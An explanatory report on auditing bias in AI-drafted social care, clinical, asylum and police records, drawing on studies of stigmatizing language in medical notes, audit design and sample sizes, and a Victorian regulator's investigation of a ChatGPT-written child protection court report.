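# Auditing bias in AI-written records that shape later decisions about people

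## What AI-written records are and who decides from them

An AI-written record is a note, summary or report about a person that a language model has wholly or partly drafted and that an organization keeps on file. Doctors' visit notes, care assessments, summaries of asylum interviews and police reports can all be written this way. People who have never met the subject then use the record to decide, for example, how urgent a referral is, how many hours of home care to fund, or whether to believe an asylum claim. Auditing these records for bias means checking whether the model describes some people differently from others when the facts are the same, and whether the difference affects those decisions.

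### From conversation to file

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. To make a record, the software gives the model source material (the source) and instructions, often with a template that has headings to fill in. The source may be a live conversation, which speech recognition first turns into a transcript, or the earlier notes in a long file. If there are too many notes for the model to process at once, the software may split the file into pieces, have the model summarize each one, and then have it summarize the summaries.

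The model writes new text rather than extracting passages from the conversation. An hour of talk comes to roughly 9,000 words and a note to a few hundred, so the note omits nearly everything said. What the model keeps depends on its instructions and on patterns in its training text. The same process can also produce a plausible sentence that nothing in the conversation supports, which engineers call a hallucination.

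In CELCIS's webinar on children's services, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, described how one record is made. A social worker talks with a child about how school is going and records the conversation with Magic Notes, a tool that many British councils use. The tool transcribes the recording and produces a draft. The social worker must edit every draft, take ownership of it and copy it into the council's case system, where it becomes a signed record. A later decision-maker may have only this final version. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) describes the transcript behind such summaries as temporary, so a reader who doubts a sentence may be unable to check it against what the child said.

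Clinical notes are produced in much the same way. According to KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, a phone records the visit, the software drops the small talk and sorts the rest into the sections of a note, and the doctor reviews and signs it. Doctors now say their findings aloud during an examination because unspoken findings don't reach the draft.

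Errors and bias can enter at each step. Speech recognition can work less well for people with some accents or with speech impediments, so their transcripts may contain more errors. The model then selects material from the transcript and rewords it, and the professional's edits can correct the draft or add new bias.

### Where the tools are in use and what hangs on them

Many US hospitals have adopted ambient scribes, software that records a consultation and drafts the note from it. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that by June 2025, 1,744 (62.6 percent) of the 2,784 US hospitals that run on Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic health records, had adopted one. The count includes every hospital in a health system that had installed a scribe or was still installing it, so some of those hospitals may have had few doctors using one.

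Doctors themselves report lower numbers. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and early February, 28 percent of physicians said they used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 30 percent for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The share who had AI summarize a patient's existing chart rose from 12 percent in 2024 to 28 percent. These summaries matter for bias because they are made from earlier records, including any slant in them.

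*The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports that NHS England began promoting AI transcription tools in January 2026 and published a registry on which suppliers certify themselves. The campaign group CARE (2026) reports that 98 percent of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through one digital platform, though this figure doesn't measure how many use it. In both England and the United States, a specialist may use the note to decide how soon to see the patient, and in the United States an insurer may use it to decide whether to pay.

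AI-written records are attractive in social care because paperwork takes up much of social workers' time. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), written for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers who averaged 45 hours a week, with 29 spent at a computer or on paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using a single AI transcription tool in 2025. A London School of Economics press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), estimates that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers.

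For adults, the record of a social work assessment helps determine what care the council will pay for, and the manager who approves the money may know the person only from that record. For children, the record can be used as evidence in court. Joung, Nam and colleagues, who tried out an AI scribe with four social workers in South Korea, argue in *Making Visible, Making Invisible* that this sets social work apart from medicine, because its records determine eligibility for welfare and shape whose needs get recognized.

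Adoption is at an earlier stage in justice and immigration. The Home Office has piloted AI summaries of asylum interviews for the caseworkers who decide whether a person gets protection. Some American police departments use software that drafts incident reports from body-camera audio, and prosecutors read those reports when they decide on charges. The Ministry of Justice is piloting AI transcription and summaries in probation services in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. Probation officers' notes affect how the service manages a person's risk.

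### Same facts, different impressions

Framing is how a record presents its facts: which ones it contains, in what order, in what words, and with how much doubt or blame. An invented case shows how much room that leaves. Mrs. Hale, who is 81, tells a social worker that she lives alone. Arthritis makes buttons and saucepans hard for her, and on one or two days a week impossible. Her daughter comes on Sundays and cooks for the week. She has fallen twice this winter. Here are two summaries of that conversation:

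> Mrs. Hale lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. On bad days she cannot do up buttons or lift a saucepan. She depends on her daughter for meals.

> Mrs. Hale lives independently and, despite arthritis, manages buttons and saucepans on most days. Her daughter visits weekly and helps with the cooking.

Every sentence in both summaries is true, but a manager with a tight budget would probably fund some help after reading the first and might well not after reading the second. This is partly because the second leaves out the falls, and partly because it has "independently" where the first has "alone," and "helps with" where the first has "depends on." If either summary had mentioned a walking frame that nobody spoke of, that would be a factual error that anyone with the recording could catch.

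Neither summary shows bias by itself. A tool might write the second kind about everyone, which would be a fault but would affect all groups equally. Omission bias is a difference between groups in which facts the summaries leave out, such as when they mention men's falls but not women's. Wording bias is a difference between groups in the words used for the same facts. Some papers call these "inclusion bias" and "linguistic bias," respectively. A model can acquire either bias without any instruction to treat people differently, because the text it learned from describes men and women, or rich and poor people, in different terms.

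An accurate summary can therefore still be biased, and checking drafts for accuracy will not show whether it is. The usual check is whether the source supports each sentence in a single record, and both summaries of Mrs. Hale pass. Bias shows only in a comparison, either across many records or between two versions of one record that differ only in, say, the person's gender. Sam Rickman's audit at the London School of Economics, described in the LSE press release, made the second kind of comparison with care records and found that Google's Gemma model played down women's needs.

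How much such differences influence a reader is a separate question. *AI Scribes in Health Care*, a 2025 editorial by Leung, Coristine and Benis, listed the effects of AI-generated notes on clinical communication and reasoning as still unknown.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's study of social work

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that researches the effects of data and AI on society, studied what happens when social workers use these tools day to day. Its report, published in February 2026, draws on 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland. The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to the advice organization CASCAIDr (2026). Most interviewees were social workers, and the rest were managers who buy or evaluate the tools and experts from industry and universities.

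The social workers had good reasons for liking the tools. Oliver Bruff, one of the study's researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that some had halved the time spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working close to nine to five for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type during them, and one used the time she saved to message children about their day at school.

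The same people described records that misrepresented someone. In the most serious case, a draft mentioned symptoms of suicidal ideation that never came up in the conversation. CARE has written that such false warnings appear in official records, but in Bruff's account the social worker caught this one before it entered the council's system. Other drafts had the wrong names.

Some complaints were about what a draft emphasized or how it was worded, rather than about false statements. One example was a draft that dwelt on the weather or the family's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were having intense arguments at home. Another social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it. Such failures can lead to omission bias and wording bias, though interviews cannot show whether they affect some groups more than others.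 Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice*, a notice for the Probation Institute, quotes the report's statement that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented in official records."

Councils rely on the social worker to catch these problems, which the industry calls having a "human in the loop," but there is no agreement on what that human should do. Some interviewees spent two minutes checking a draft for glaring errors before pasting it in, while others checked every line and saved no time. No one reported errors surviving in their own records, yet some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Unless the institute interviewed only careful reviewers, some interviewees must have missed errors in their own records. The problem isn't limited to social work. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California,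 San Francisco, told KFF Health News that "humans stink at maintaining vigilance over time." Even a vigilant reader sees only one draft at a time, and Parker, the institute's associate director, points out that a low-level but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than an incorrect statement.

Nobody knows how often any of this happens, because most councils have not measured it. They bought the tools to cope with a shortage of money and staff, so they evaluate them by counting the hours saved. A few better-resourced councils went further and involved people with experience of care, and others told the institute that they wanted to but could not afford it. According to Parker, councils lack detailed information on how rival tools compare for accuracy or bias. She also accepts that a tool used responsibly may produce records as good as, or better than, a stretched social worker's own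 notes. That seems right, so an audit should compare the tool's records with the notes people wrote before it arrived, as well as with a perfect record.

Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute wants the government to make councils list their use of the tools in a public register of algorithms. Bruff also wanted decision-makers to be able to identify AI use more easily. Quality control can make that harder. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that records are personal to the child and do not look as though AI produced them, which is sensible but does not tell a judge how the text was produced.

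### What the subject of a record can see

The person a record describes is badly placed to notice framing. KFF Health News describes a patient in Pennsylvania whose doctor showed her the AI summary at the end of a check-up. She could reread it at home and thought it incredibly thorough. She could check it against her memory, but she couldn't know what the same AI scribe would have written about a man with the same arthritis. Many people see less of their records than she did. Some adults who were in care as children read their files only years after others acted on them. A refusal of care will usually cite the person's level of need, not the adjectives that made the need look small.

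Meers and colleagues asked carers in England how they felt about AI-written notes in care assessments. They recruited 1,127 carers through an online panel and analyzed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Each read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a home assessment. In one version, the social worker types notes. In another, AI software records and summarizes the conversation, and the social worker reviews and corrects the summary. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary unchecked. In all three, the social worker then decides Alex's needs from the notes. The carers rated the fairness of the process on nine five-point scales.

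| Average rating (out of 5) | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Impartial, with no prejudice | 3.94 | 3.79 | 3.21 |
| Treated Alex as a person, not just a case | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected privacy and confidentiality | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

On six of the nine scales, including information and impartiality, the checked AI summary did about as well as typed notes, with no statistically significant difference. It did worse on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only the minimum information. Removing the check lowered the ratings on nearly every scale. The sample was not representative of the public and the case was hypothetical, but the drop was large enough to leave little doubt that these carers valued the check.

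They trust a review that the scenario describes as thorough, with corrections wherever the summary departs from the conversation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews suggest that many real reviews are much quicker. Some respondents also believed the software was neutral, though no check had established this. One enthusiast wrote that AI "has no bias and can be objective."

More cautious carers wanted the person being assessed to get a copy of the summary and a chance to correct it. Given the second summary, Mrs. Hale could put her falls back in, but she could not tell whether the tool tends to leave falls out of women's summaries.

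## What research on medical notes shows about wording and decisions

Well before AI scribes arrived, medical researchers were studying how the wording of human-written notes affects readers. They concentrated on stigmatizing language, which casts doubt on a patient, blames them or disparages their character without adding needed information. An audit of AI-written records can use their categories and compare its results with their measurements, though some of these categories and measurements fit machine-written text poorly.

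### Doubt, blame and disparagement

Several later teams took their categories from *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park, Saha and colleagues, 2021). Park's team randomly selected 600 notes written over a year at one internal medicine clinic. Two of the researchers read the notes in batches of 100, marking every passage that seemed to express a feeling about the patient, until a batch contained no new kinds. About 20 notes per 100 had such a passage.

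Researchers identified five kinds of negative language in physicians' notes. Some physicians questioned a patient's credibility ("He claims that nicotine patches don't work for him") or disapproved of the patient's reasoning or behavior. Others portrayed the patient as difficult or wrote as if giving orders ("I have instructed her"). A few quoted dialect or bad grammar for no medical reason, such as a statement that a bandage got "a li'l wet."

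Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, sort similar material into doubt, blame and maligning (that is, disparagement), partly on the basis of a taxonomy that McArthur and colleagues published the same year. For an experiment on language models as readers, the team wrote neutral and stigmatizing versions of the same points:

| Type | Neutral version | Stigmatizing version |
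|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Doubt | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort with range of motion testing" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
| Disparagement | "based on his own research, he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

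The pair about the pain score changes only the wording. The pair about oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, also changes the facts, because "frequently" is a different claim from "sometimes" and only one version mentions running out early. A reader who treats this patient more warily may be responding to the extra information rather than the wording. Auditors who write their own pairs can easily make the same mistake.

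Whether a note seems to blame the patient often depends on what it leaves out. Park and colleagues classify "he has not been taking his blood pressure medication" as neutral, but they classify the statement that a patient "had neglected to refill" hers as disapproving. They count a passage as positive when the physician includes the patient's own reason, such as that iron tablets make her constipated. A summary that drops the reason therefore moves toward blame even if it uses no harsh words, so omission and wording are hard to separate in practice.

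Reporting verbs are harder to classify. *Beyond Words*, a guide for teaching medical students, contrasts a patient "with 10/10 pain" with one "stating he has 10/10 pain." The second wording turns the pain from a fact into a possibly suspect account. But "states" is also a normal way to show where information came from, and a scribe that uses it for everything every patient says is treating them alike. Quotation marks are ambiguous too. Trainees who commented on them in a 2018 experiment disagreed about whether quoting a patient showed empathy or disbelief.

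### Experiments on readers

That 2018 experiment is the model for most later ones. Researchers at an urban academic medical center wrote two notes, one stigmatizing and one neutral, about Mr. R, an invented 28-year-old with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. They based the stigmatizing note on phrases from the center's real records. In it Mr. R "refuses" his oxygen mask, while in the neutral note he "is not tolerating" it. The stigmatizing note also mentions a request for a bus token and time spent hanging out with friends outside a McDonald's. A computer randomly assigned each of 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) to read one version.

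Readers of the stigmatizing note had a worse opinion of Mr. R. Their attitudes averaged 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his pain treatment, and on a scale from 2 to 7, where higher means more aggressive relief, they averaged 4.7 against 5.3. (These are the corrected figures. The abstract still carries older ones.)

Park and colleagues point out that the clinically relevant information was the same in both notes. But the notes differed in about 20 places, and some of those differences were extra details rather than rewordings, so the experiment can't show whether the wording or the choice of details caused the harm.

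Many readers of the stigmatizing note recognized its slant. When asked how the note's author felt about Mr. R, only 45 percent of them thought the author was neutral or positive, compared with 88 percent of those who read the neutral version. As a group, readers of the stigmatizing note still gave him less pain relief. This is a reason to doubt that later decision-makers will discount biased wording just because they can recognize it.

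Sheth, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders*, ran a similar test with 366 students at three Chicago-area medical schools. The invented patient was in opioid withdrawal, and the students chose his treatment by answering two multiple-choice questions. Those who read the stigmatizing version chose less effective treatment (p = 0.027), but the effect was very small, with wording accounting for 1.3 percent of the variation in scores. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one who read the neutral version would have made the better choices about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. The amount of teaching students had received about addiction accounted for 3.3 percent of the variation, but it was not randomly assigned.

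A single label can shift readers' opinions of a person. Kelly and colleagues gave clinicians a description of either a "substance abuser" or a person "having a substance use disorder." Park and colleagues report that those who read "abuser" agreed more that the person was to blame and deserved punishment, and less that the person needed treatment. *When Words Shape Care* describes the readers in one of these experiments as mental health professionals, which matters because nearly everyone else in this research was still in training. Kelly's readers, though, gave opinions on a questionnaire and did not prescribe treatment.

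Other experiments have mixed results. In *Biased Language in Simulated Handoffs and Clinician Recall and Attitudes*, Wesevich, Langan and colleagues (2024) had 169 residents and students listen to recorded handoffs, the spoken summaries doctors give to colleagues taking over their patients. Each participant was assigned three handoffs, with the biased or neutral version of each chosen at random. Biased handoffs lowered attitude scores from 28.5 to 25.9 on a 9-to-45 scale for adult patients, and from 25.2 to 23.1 on an 8-to-40 scale for children.

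Biased handoffs hardly changed recall of the key clinical fact. After them, 88 percent of answers were right, compared with 92 percent after neutral ones, a gap that chance could easily produce (P = .12). The exception was handoffs that blamed the patient, where 77 percent of answers were right, compared with 93 percent for the neutral versions. Handoffs that cast doubt on the patient seemed, if anything, to go with slightly better recall, though chance could explain that difference too. In one case, the biased version only added that a 14-year-old boy who might be having an allergic reaction was "a pretty darn anxious kid," and attitude scores toward him were nearly the same for both versions (25.3 against 25.4).

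In *Transmission of Bias in the Medical Record* (2023), 75 trainees in rehabilitation medicine read a note about a patient with a spinal cord injury. The stigmatizing version of the note lowered their attitudes toward the patient by 4.8 points but made no significant difference to their general views of people with disabilities (P = 0.81).

There is good evidence that stigmatizing language worsens attitudes toward patients, since four separate experiments found this effect for different patients. The evidence on treatment is more limited. Only the sickle cell and opioid withdrawal experiments found worse treatment choices, and a trial of Sheth's size would miss an effect as small as Sheth's about four times in ten. This section includes no published null result on treatment, but that is weak reassurance because researchers and journals are often slower to publish null results.

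### Whose notes contain it

How often researchers find stigmatizing language depends heavily on what they count. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 hospital admission notes for a list of words such as "belligerent" and "noncompliant" and flagged 2.5 percent of the notes. Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University searched 13,065,081 notes only for language about patients' credibility and found wording that undermined it in 0.82 percent, according to Medical Economics' *Study: Clinicians more often question credibility of Black patients in medical notes*.

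At the other extreme, Zolezzi, Elamin and colleagues (2026), in *Words Matter*, judged 62.7 percent of 300 mental health notes in Qatar potentially stigmatizing. Their definition included phrases that put the disorder before the person, such as "a schizophrenic patient." Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, used a trained language classifier on the records of 18,646 patients giving birth and found at least one instance of stigmatizing language for 49.3 percent of them. They searched all the notes from each patient's stay, about 11 per patient, and counted routine-sounding phrases such as "poor effort with pushing." A supplier's report that 1 percent of its drafts contain stigmatizing language is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used.

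The large American studies mostly found more negative wording in notes about Black patients than in notes about white patients. Himmelstein and colleagues found that the share of notes containing the listed words was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients, a relative increase of about a quarter. Among patients with diabetes, the gap was 2.1 points. Which clinician wrote the note explained almost none of the variation, so the gap did not come from a few clinicians.

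Hulchafo and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.22 for Black patients after adjusting for age, marital status, insurance and language. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Beach's team reported 1.29. Black patients had 16 percent higher odds of wording that questioned their sincerity and 50 percent higher odds of wording that questioned their competence, such as "poor historian," medical shorthand for someone who gives an unclear account of their illness. An earlier study of more than 40,000 notes also found that negative descriptions, such as "aggressive," were more common in notes about Black patients.

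For other groups the picture is much less uniform:

- **Hispanic patients.** Himmelstein and colleagues found no clear difference from white patients, and neither did Hulchafo and colleagues after adjustment. In Beach's data, wording that doubted sincerity was less common for Hispanic patients and wording that doubted competence more common.
- **Asian patients.** Himmelstein's and Beach's teams both found less of the language they counted. In the birth records there was no clear difference.
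- **Women and men.** Himmelstein and colleagues found no clear difference across all admissions. Walker, Love and colleagues (2025), in *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, studied intensive care notes from a Boston hospital and found 25 percent more doubt markers (words like "claims" and "allegedly") in notes about men, which is the reverse of some earlier findings.

Walker's team also found stigmatizing labels for Black patients at 1.16 times the rate for white patients, but no clear difference in doubt markers. Zolezzi and colleagues found no link with ethnicity or gender, but only ten of their patients were Black, too few to rule much out.

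*An innovative method to track stigmatizing language in addiction treatment clinical notes*, from the Recovery Research Institute, describes a study of 30,391 patients with substance-related diagnoses in one New England health system. Black patients had higher rates of stigmatizing language in their notes, but the Center for Health Care Strategies' *The Incidence and Disparities in Use of Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes* (2025) reports that the difference disappeared after adjustment for other characteristics.

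Adjusting for insurance can remove part of the gap that Black patients actually experience. This happens if clinicians write more harshly about people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and Black patients are more often on Medicaid. In the birth records, the odds ratio was 1.39 before adjustment and 1.22 after it. An audit should report both, because the raw figure describes what is in people's files and the adjusted one helps to locate the cause.

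The largest gaps may involve characteristics other than race and gender. In Walker's study of intensive care notes, patients with opioid use disorder had 3.8 times as many doubt markers per note as patients without it, and uninsured patients had nearly five times as many as privately insured patients. The study apparently compared patients on one characteristic at a time, so these gaps overlap, and a patient's condition may explain some of the wording. The gaps are still large enough that an audit limited to race and gender could miss the people described least favorably in records.

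In the same study, hospital social workers used doubt markers at 5.3 times the physicians' rate. They may relay more secondhand accounts, for which "reportedly" is accurate. Counting doubt markers in social care records therefore can't distinguish bias from accurate reporting of what others said.

Counting only negative language can also mislead. Black patients in the birth study also had higher odds of positive language (1.18), so their notes may simply have contained more comments of every kind. Hispanic patients showed no excess of stigmatizing language but had somewhat lower odds of positive language (0.90), a difference that an audit of negative language alone would have missed.

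### Does the wording itself steer care?

Outside experiments, it is hard to separate the effect of a phrase from the effect of whatever led someone to write it. Georges, Courtepatte and colleagues (2025) studied a decision much like those that rest on AI-written records in *Health Care Practitioner Bias and Access to Inpatient Rehabilitation Services*. Rehabilitation centers decide whether to admit a patient from a referral packet that contains parts of the medical record. Of 55 patients with gunshot or stab wounds, 58 percent were refused at least once, compared with 28 percent of 268 patients hurt in car crashes (odds ratio 3.51).

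The researchers then read the full hospital records of 25 patients from each group. Staff had questioned the credibility of the violently injured patients more often, and had more often put "apparently" or "claims" before their accounts of what happened. The study found both unequal access and unequal language, but it did not test whether the language led to the refusals. The centers also knew that the patient had been shot or stabbed, and they had asked for police contact details in 73 percent of those cases. They might have refused the same people even if the records had been neutral.

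Katie Brooks, a physician at San Francisco General Hospital, and her colleagues studied diagnostic errors in a similar way. Relias Media reports that their patients had died or needed intensive care within 48 hours of admission, and that about a quarter had had a diagnostic error. Kusterbeck explains that clinicians had reviewed each chart for errors in an earlier study, and Brooks's team related those errors to the stigmatizing language in the charts. Here too, a link could arise even if the wording did not cause the errors. A confused or frightened patient is harder to diagnose and also more likely to annoy the staff. The reviewers had also read the charts, so the wording could have influenced their judgments about errors.

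To show that a phrase affects care, researchers need cases in which its use varies for reasons unrelated to the patient. Suppose many people with known heart failure arrive at an emergency department short of breath. Some triage nurses write "heart failure" in the reason for the visit, and others write only "short of breath." If doctors order fewer tests for a blood clot in the lung when the note mentions heart failure, that might be good judgment, because the nurse may have noticed something that made a clot less likely. But if later follow-up finds clots equally common in both groups, the phrase gave no information about clots and still changed what the doctors did. Such follow-up provides stronger evidence than the association alone.

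*Words matter* (2025), a study of people in treatment for opioid addiction, still leaves to further research whether differences in stigmatizing language contribute to differences in treatment outcomes. That seems a fair summary of the field evidence. The randomized experiments make a causal effect plausible, and the hospital studies show that such language appears in notes about people who are also getting worse care.

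### What carries over to AI-written records

A written case with multiple-choice answers is an artificial task for a hospital doctor, who would normally meet Mr. R and might change her mind. It is closer to the ordinary work of a manager who approves home care from a file or a caseworker who reads an asylum summary. These readers may depend on the text more than the trainees would in practice, so the experiments could understate the effect on them. But eligibility rules may leave a manager less discretion than a doctor has over pain relief. Medical vignettes can't show whether wording affects these readers more or less than it affects doctors, which is a good reason for an organization to test its own readers.

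It is also uncertain whether experience makes readers less susceptible to stigmatizing language. In the sickle cell experiment, residents had more negative attitudes than students whichever note they read. In Himmelstein's data, physicians used slightly less stigmatizing language with each year since graduation, but they may still be influenced by it when they read it.

AI drafts probably contain less slanted wording than Mr. R's note, whose two versions differed in about 20 places over a page or so. Beach's team found credibility-undermining language in fewer than one real note in a hundred, and an AI draft seems more likely to contain one mild phrase than a string of hostile ones. The case of the boy described as anxious shows that a single remark may have no measurable effect. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every slightly slanted summary affects care as much as Mr. R's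 note affected his pain relief.

Thousands of clinicians, each with their own habits, wrote the notes in these studies. By contrast, a council or hospital may use one model for everybody, so a slight bias in how that model describes women or people with addictions would recur throughout the files. Each effect might be small, but the total could still be large.

A more serious problem with borrowing the taxonomy is that its categories catch insult and suspicion but not understatement. They came from reading notes by physicians who were sometimes irritated. The LSE audit found a model playing down women's needs, which does not involve doubt, blame or disparagement. No category in the table above would flag the summary in which Mrs. Hale "lives independently" and "manages" her saucepans. The summary might even score as positive, since Park and colleagues give "She is active, enjoys her independence,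 and likes to travel" as an example of warm, humanizing language. That sentence is kind in a clinic, but a similar one in an application for home care could reduce the hours of help the applicant gets.

The medical categories are a reasonable starting point for health records, where a model may copy phrasing that expresses suspicion of the patient from earlier notes. Walker's team found that stigmatizing language clustered far more by patient than by author, possibly in part because clinicians reuse one another's text. Auditors need to add categories that fit other decisions: how severe the need sounds in social care, how certain the account sounds in asylum cases, and how dangerous the person sounds in probation.

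### How small a difference an audit should be able to detect

The medical findings also indicate how much data an audit needs. The table uses standard formulas to convert five of them into the approximate sample sizes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the same size at the 5 percent significance level. These sizes are for two equal groups of independent observations. Real audits will usually need larger samples, because several notes may be about the same person or several answers may come from the same reader.

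| What the audit compares | Difference found in the medical research | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' attitudes (Wesevich and colleagues, adult cases) | 2.6 points on a scale from 9 to 45 | about 30 responses |
| Readers' treatment choices (Sheth and colleagues) | 1.3 percent of the variation | about 300 readers |
| People with any stigmatizing language in their notes (Hulchafo and colleagues) | odds ratio of 1.22, from a base of 47 percent | about 1,600 people |
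| Notes with listed words (Himmelstein and colleagues) | 0.67 percentage points, from a base of about 2.5 percent | about 9,600 notes |
| Notes that undermine credibility (Medical Economics) | odds ratio of 1.29, from a base of about 0.8 percent | about 27,000 notes |

Researchers often measure attitudes, partly because they are easy to test, but attitudes are a poor substitute for decisions. A reader test should be able to detect an effect on decisions of about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), which takes roughly 400 readers for each version. This target is slightly smaller than the effect Sheth and colleagues found, which is sensible because small studies that reach statistical significance tend to overstate their effects.

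For wording, a reasonable target is to detect an odds ratio of 1.2. If the phrases are rare, this takes tens of thousands of live notes, more than many councils hold, so smaller organizations will do better to measure something common, such as whether a summary mentions a documented need. A pilot with 50 readers and 500 notes could detect a shift in attitudes but would probably miss every other difference in the table.

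## Setting the audit's questions and getting the records

Asking whether a record-writing tool is biased can mean asking any of three questions, and an auditor needs different data for each.

| Question | Data needed | What a "yes" proves |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool treat groups differently? | Drafts made from pairs of sources that differ only in the person's group, with several runs of each | The person's group affects what the tool writes |
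| Does the tool change the framing of its source? | Real sources and the drafts the tool made from them | The tool adds, drops, hardens or softens material, perhaps for everyone equally |
| Does the change alter decisions? | Decisions by readers who each get one of several framings at random | Framing of that kind changes what such readers decide |

A gap between groups in the finished records doesn't prove that the tool caused it. If a council finds that its AI-written assessments make men's needs sound more serious than women's, the social workers may have questioned the men more closely, and the tool may have accurately recorded what was said. The council can't tell whether the tool caused the gap without the recordings or a paired test.

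Three "yes" answers establish harm only if they concern the same feature of the text. Suppose an audit finds that drafts leave out women's falls more often than men's, and a reader test finds that managers fund less care when a summary contains the word "manages." Together, these results don't show that leaving out falls reduces the care women get. To test that, the auditor still has to give managers summaries with and without the falls.

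An organization that can answer only one question should usually choose the first. The auditor can invent the cases, so the test requires access to the tool but no one's personal data. Suppliers can also run such a test, as Axon has done for race with Draft One, its software for writing police reports.

### Choosing the decision, the groups and the harmful direction

An audit should begin with a particular decision and the person who makes it, because the rules for that decision determine which details matter. In England, for example, the rules on care for adults treat someone as unable to do a task if doing it causes them significant pain or takes them much longer than normal. A summary that says only that Mrs. Hale "manages buttons" leaves out the pain or extra time involved, which the manager needs to know about to apply those rules.

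The choice of groups depends on who uses the service and what earlier research has found. Race and sex are obvious candidates, but the widest gaps in the intensive care notes involved people with opioid use disorder and people without insurance. The organization must also know which group each person belongs to. That information is often stored in a different system from the records, and it may be incomplete. A council, for example, may have everyone's age but only some people's ethnicity. Invented pairs avoid this problem because the auditor sets the characteristic.

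Whether softer or harsher wording harms a person depends on the decision. When services are allocated by need, softened wording can leave a person with less help, so the auditor looks for missing symptoms, weaker words for severity and cheerful remarks about coping. When a decision turns on credibility, as in an asylum claim, harsh or doubtful wording harms the applicant. "She claims that soldiers came to the house" is worse for her than "soldiers came to the house," while a calm, understated account of the same events might do no harm or might make them sound less dangerous than they were.

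Some records affect two people in opposite ways. If a police report understates what a suspect did, the suspect may benefit and the victim may lose protection. A probation record that understates a man's risk can help him and endanger his former partner. The auditor therefore has to decide, for each person, whether overstatement or understatement counts as harmful.

Before anyone looks at results, the audit plan should state in writing the decision, the groups, the expected direction of any bias and a pair of example sentences. Otherwise, if a tool calls women "independent" more often than men, colleagues could reasonably disagree about whether that is respectful or a way of denying them care. The auditor can still report a result in the other direction, but the report should label it as unexpected.

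### The doll in the court report

In the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offenses that did not concern the child. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), examined the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

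The report stated that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the family's strengths because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys." It also reduced violent sexual behavior to "alleged misconduct." A reader could see that something was wrong from the report alone, since it contained both passages about the doll. Yet the worker's manager approved it and the department sent it to court. About a week later, a department lawyer reading it on the day of another hearing noticed the strange language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one.

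OVIC found that the report's faults, including the softened wording, did not change any decision by the court or the department. The court had already removed the child from the parents' care. OVIC still found a serious breach of the duty to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate. Although a doll is an age-appropriate toy, the regulator treated the passage as inaccurate because of the picture it gave of the parents' care. It therefore applied an accuracy rule to framing, at least in an extreme case.

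OVIC took the passage as a sign that ChatGPT had failed to understand the context. That is likely, but nobody could see the worker's prompt. If it described what the father did with the doll, ChatGPT turned evidence of danger into praise. If it mentioned only that the child had a doll and other toys, ChatGPT wrote a fair summary of incomplete notes, and the worker failed to notice the contradiction. A better model might solve only the first of these problems.

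The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. Senior staff flagged 100 for signs of ChatGPT, such as American spelling, elaborate vocabulary or overly positive descriptions. They often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from the software or from the unit's generally poor practice, and sometimes they disagreed with each other. The department's logs showed that nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of the workforce, had opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023, but not what anyone had entered or received. The department emailed those employees to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

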